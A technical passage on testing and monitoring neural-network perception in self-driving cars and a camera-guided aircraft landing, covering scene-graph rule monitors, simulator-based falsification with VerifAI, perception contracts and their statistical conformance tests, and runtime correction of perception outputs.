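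Toledo and colleagues monitored three leading systems from CARLA's public driving leaderboard. On average, a system violated 71% of the rules in at least one test. Toledo describes individual cases in a later dissertation. A system called Interfuser failed to follow a curve and crossed into the opposing lane. LAV missed the entrance to its lane after a left turn and drove onto the median, and TCP went through an intersection without stopping.

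The 71% figure counts a rule as violated after one failure, so it does not measure how often the systems drove badly. A system that broke each of ten rules once in 1,000 tests would score 100%, while one that broke only one of the rules, but in every test, would score 10%. The violations also do not show whether perception or planning was at fault. Interfuser may have misjudged the curve, or seen it correctly and steered badly.

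According to Toledo, the rule language captures 76% of the rules in Virginia's driving code. A rule can refer only to objects and relations in the graph. *Scene Flow Specifications*, which concerns richer rules about behaviour over time, says that scene graphs close only part of the gap between sensor data and safety rules.

In CARLA, software can build the graph from the simulator's record of the scene. Toledo tested vision-language models as graph generators for real camera images. If the generator and the driving system miss the same pedestrian, the monitor reports no violation.

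### Searching a simulator for crashes

A monitor waits for a violation, whereas falsification searches for one. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, combined a simulator, a vehicle-level requirement and a search procedure. To describe the scenes, they used Scenic, a programming language in which a tester can fix some properties and give ranges for others, such as "another car 5 to 8 metres behind this one". VerifAI picks values, the simulator renders the scene and runs the vehicle in it, and a monitor scores the result. For the distance requirement, one such score is

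$$\rho = \min_t \big(\text{dist}(t) - \Delta\big)$$

A negative score means the vehicle came too close. Suppose the limit is 2 metres and the smallest distances in three runs are 6, 4 and 2.5 metres. Subtracting the limit gives scores of 4, 2 and 0.5, so the search tries more scenes like the third. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for all three runs.

In one experiment, a disabled car and some traffic cones blocked the road. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the vehicle began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The vehicle had to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the new lane. VerifAI varied the initial positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the test vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. In these tests, the network failed to detect the cones when the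 disabled car behind them was orange, so the vehicle changed lanes too late and hit the car.

The description of this failure uses human terms, although nobody had looked inside the network. A developer can respond by adding training images of cones in front of orange objects. VerifAI also collects failures in a table with one column for each scene property, which helps identify the properties that failures share.

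Dreossi and colleagues also recreated a March 2017 crash in Tempe (not the fatal crash of 2018), in which a driver turning left hit an automated car going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other until just before impact, so better object recognition alone would not have solved the problem. The researchers varied the initial positions to estimate how early a warning from a "smart intersection" would have to arrive to prevent the collision reliably.

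Testing the whole vehicle also shows which perception errors are dangerous, which a list of classification errors alone does not. Seshia describes an emergency braking system that used the image classifier Inception-v3. The analysis first replaced the network with a simpler function to find situations in which a wrong answer would matter. It then searched for images from those situations that the real network misclassified. Some of the misclassifications it found did not matter for braking, but another was a real hazard.

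A search that finds no violation proves little, because it covers only some of the scenes that the description allows, and the description varies only what its author thought to vary. VerifAI found the orange car because the description varied car colour. The description did not vary lighting, cone material or camera noise, so the search could not have revealed whether the network also failed on wet cones.

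Testing in simulation also assumes that the renderer reproduces the visual features the network relies on. If the simulator lights all pedestrians evenly, a network that depends on street lamps may detect every pedestrian. A network may also fail in a simulated scene with an orange car because the simulator draws the car's paint without reflections. A team could check whether this failure occurs outside the simulator by photographing real cones in front of orange and grey cars, with everything else unchanged.

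### Deriving a limit on perception errors

A vehicle-level requirement can also produce a target for the network alone. A perception contract states, for each true state of the world, which perception outputs the rest of the system can tolerate. Suppose a car is $d$ metres from the centre of its lane, with positive values to the right, and must stay within 0.5 metres of it. A network estimates the offset as $d + e$, where $e$ is its error. At each step, the controller corrects half the estimated offset:

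$$d' = d - 0.5\,(d + e) = 0.5\,d - 0.5\,e$$

If the car starts within the limit, the first term is at most 0.25 metres. With an error of at most 0.4 metres, the second term is at most 0.2 metres. The new offset is then at most 0.45 metres, so the car is still within the limit, and the same argument applies to every later step. With an error of 0.6 metres, the new offset can reach 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 metres, and the guarantee fails. This happens if the car is 0.5 metres to the right and the network places it 0.1 metres to the left, because the controller then steers it further to the right.

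The tolerable error depends on where the car is. For the new offset to stay within 0.5 metres, the error must satisfy

$$|e| \le 1 - |d|$$

The network is allowed to be wrong by up to one metre when the vehicle is at the centre of the lane, but by only half a metre when it is at the edge of the permitted range. These limits give the network's developers a more precise target than a general demand for accuracy would. They can accept larger errors near the centre and concentrate on images from near the edge.

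Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function $M$ that assigns a set of permitted outputs to each state $x$. It must meet two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Conformance:}\quad & h(x,e) \in M(x) \;\text{ for every state } x \text{ and environment } e \text{ in the chosen sets} \\
\text{Correctness:}\quad & \text{the system meets its requirement if } h \text{ is replaced by } M
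\end{aligned}$$

In these conditions, $h$ is the perception system, and $e$ now stands for environmental conditions such as the direction of the light. In the lane example, the calculation with 0.4 metres establishes correctness for the contract "the estimate lies within 0.4 metres of the true offset", but it does not show that any network conforms to it.

The two conditions conflict, because loosening a contract makes it easier for a network to conform to but harder to use in proving safety. A contract that permits any output is useless for proving safety, and no real network will conform to one that permits only perfect estimates.

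### Testing a contract on an aircraft landing

Li and colleagues applied contracts to a prototype system that uses a camera to land an aircraft. Neural networks and conventional vision software estimate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The rest of the system uses this estimate to guide the aircraft down a 3-degree slope to the touchdown area from 2,300 metres away. They also studied a drone that flies through a sequence of gates. The drone's state has 12 dimensions, compared with three for the lane-keeping system in earlier work on contracts.

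The perception systems are too complex for existing tools that verify neural networks, so Li and colleagues test conformance by sampling. They draw random states and environments, run the perception system on the resulting images, and compare its estimates with the true values. A regression predicts the typical estimate for each state, which becomes the centre of the permitted set. A second regression finds a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates. The number of samples comes from a standard statistical bound:

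$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the measured conformance may overstate the true value, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger overstatement. For $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.01, the formula gives about 23,000 samples. If 96% of the sampled estimates lie within the contract, a team can claim at least 95% conformance with 99% confidence. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.001 requires about 2.3 million samples.

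This bound holds for a contract the team fixed before looking at the samples. The algorithm fits the centre and radius to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, so the measured conformance can be too high. To rely on the percentage, a team would have to measure it again on fresh images.

If the resulting contract allows the system to violate its requirement, the algorithm narrows the range of states and environments and tries again. It continues until it proves the requirement for the remaining range or finds a counterexample. Li and colleagues show that the search ends this way provided that the contracts become more exact as the range shrinks. For both aircraft, they found a set of environments in which the contract establishes the requirement, as well as conditions that could make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

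This result resembles an operational design domain (ODD), but it comes from measurements of the network and from what the aircraft can tolerate. An engineer could write "no landing towards a low sun" into the operating conditions and justify it. Engineers usually propose the conditions and then test the network in them.

The proof of correctness assumes that every estimate lies within the contract, but sampling can only estimate the percentage that do. If a landing uses 300 images and 99% of estimates conform, an average of three estimates per landing will fall outside the contract. Their effect depends on when they occur. The controller may recover from three isolated errors, but a low sun could cause all three in succession near the ground. An average over random states and environments does not distinguish between these cases.

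### Using a contract while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle on the road cannot access directly. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) start from each perception output instead. They estimate the set of true states that could have led to it, and have the controller act on the riskiest one. If the network reports a car 30 metres ahead and that distance could be wrong by up to 8 metres, the controller behaves as if the gap were 22 metres.

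They tested the correction in simulation on cruise control systems that used YOLO to detect the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to find the lane, in different weather and on different roads. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios, and the correction made 33 of these safe. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average, so the correction did not prevent violations simply by making the vehicle drive very slowly.

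Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance. They learned the set of possible states from data, using a network that also estimates its own uncertainty, so the true state can lie outside the set. In that case, even the riskiest state in the controller's set may be safer than the true one.

Missed objects are harder to correct than wrong distances. In one of the rainy or foggy scenes, the network does not detect the vehicle ahead. A contract that the network satisfies in those conditions would have to include "no vehicle" among the possible outputs when a vehicle is close. Under the reversed contract, a "no vehicle" output could then mean that a vehicle is close, so the car would have to slow down every time the network detected no vehicle. A tighter contract would avoid this, but the network would violate it in the scenes where it misses vehicles.

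### What the conformance test leaves out

A contract sets a numerical limit on a perception system's output, which is easier to state and test than a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. But engineers still cannot say for which images the output will meet the limit. A claim that a system conforms covers every image that the chosen states and environments can produce, so a finite sample can support it only statistically.

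The notation $h(x,e)$ also implicitly assumes that the state and the listed environmental conditions determine the perception output. This is correct in a simulator, because the program fixes everything else about the image. A real camera image of a runway also depends on tyre marks, dirt on the lens and nearby vehicles, so two images taken from the same position in the same sunlight can lead to different estimates. Seshia and colleagues' definition of semantic robustness makes the same assumption.

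Miao and colleagues acknowledge that identifying every environmental factor that influences a perception system can be hard, and assume that experts will name the dominant ones. Weather had only a weak effect in Kuznietsov and colleagues' tests, which suggests that experts could easily choose the wrong factors. A contract that covers rain and fog could hold throughout a simulated test and still fail on standing pedestrians.

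One remedy is to record real journeys with an independent reference for the true state, such as precise satellite positioning. A team can then check the network's errors on real images against the contract, and against its errors in simulated scenes with the same listed conditions. If the real errors vary much more than the simulated ones, the list or the renderer leaves out something that affects the network's output. The comparison does not identify the missing factor, but the images with the largest errors would be a good place to look for it.

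Li and colleagues describe a related method that does not begin by measuring the network. It starts from the vehicle's requirement and calculates the weakest assumption about perception under which the requirement holds. Researchers used it to analyse the taxiing network TaxiNet. The assumption does not depend on any particular network, so a team can keep it when retraining or replacing the network, but still has to test whether the new network satisfies it.

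### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model might not output a list of objects or an estimate of the lane offset. Without these outputs, engineers cannot check consistency rules on object classes and boxes, or a contract on the estimated offset.

Requirements on the vehicle's behaviour still apply when its perception system does not represent scenes as people do. VerifAI treats the simulated system as a black box, and a scene-graph monitor can get its description of the scene from a source other than the perception system. Toledo fine-tuned two driving systems by treating violations of scene-graph rules as training errors, which reduced their driving infractions. A separate mechanism, which adjusts the control output when a violation is imminent, reduced infractions in three systems with different architectures.

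A contract can also move from the perception output to the control command. In the lane example, let $u$ be the distance by which the model moves the car towards the left in one step. The new offset is $d - u$, so the car stays within 0.5 metres of the centre if

$$d - 0.5 \;\le\; u \;\le\; d + 0.5$$

If the car is 0.5 metres to the right, the model must move it between 0 and 1 metre to the left. A team can test this on images with known offsets, regardless of how the model works internally. A violation would not show whether the model located the lane wrongly or steered badly, so developers would have less guidance on which data to collect.

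Human-readable intermediate outputs help engineers locate errors, which is a strong reason to keep them. If a vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian and its object list contains the pedestrian in every frame, the engineers can start looking for the fault in the planner. They can also check the list for consistency, compare it with a second sensor and use "pedestrian missing from the list" as an event in a fault tree.

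The case against making the planner depend on such a list is that the list discards information. In the Tempe crash, a planner that received more of the sensor data might have responded to the woman's steady movement across the road even if no class fitted her. Such a planner might also respond to the movement of an e-scooter rider whom a detector labels "person".

Developers could try to get both benefits by having the model plan from its full representation and adding a separate head that outputs objects for people to read. The object list would then be like a concept probe's output, in that the model could report a pedestrian and still plan a path that does not account for the pedestrian. Gagvani and colleagues found a weak link between a planner's visual features and its braking, which gives some reason for concern.

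A team can test the connection between the object list and the planned path by editing scenes. If it adds a pedestrian to the road ahead, both should change. If only the list changes, the list is not evidence that the planner takes pedestrians into account. If only the path changes, the vehicle may be safe in that scene, but a monitor that relies on the list would miss the pedestrian.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules over time directly in an embedding space. They argue that the extra networks that turn observations into statements such as "the gripper holds the cup" are often expensive, brittle and out of line with the intended meaning. In robot manipulation tasks, their monitor agreed well with what actually happened. This approach could suit a driving model without an object list,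 but the monitor then depends on whether distances in the embedding space correspond to differences that matter for the task. A change in the light may alter the embedding of a street scene far more than a distant pedestrian does.
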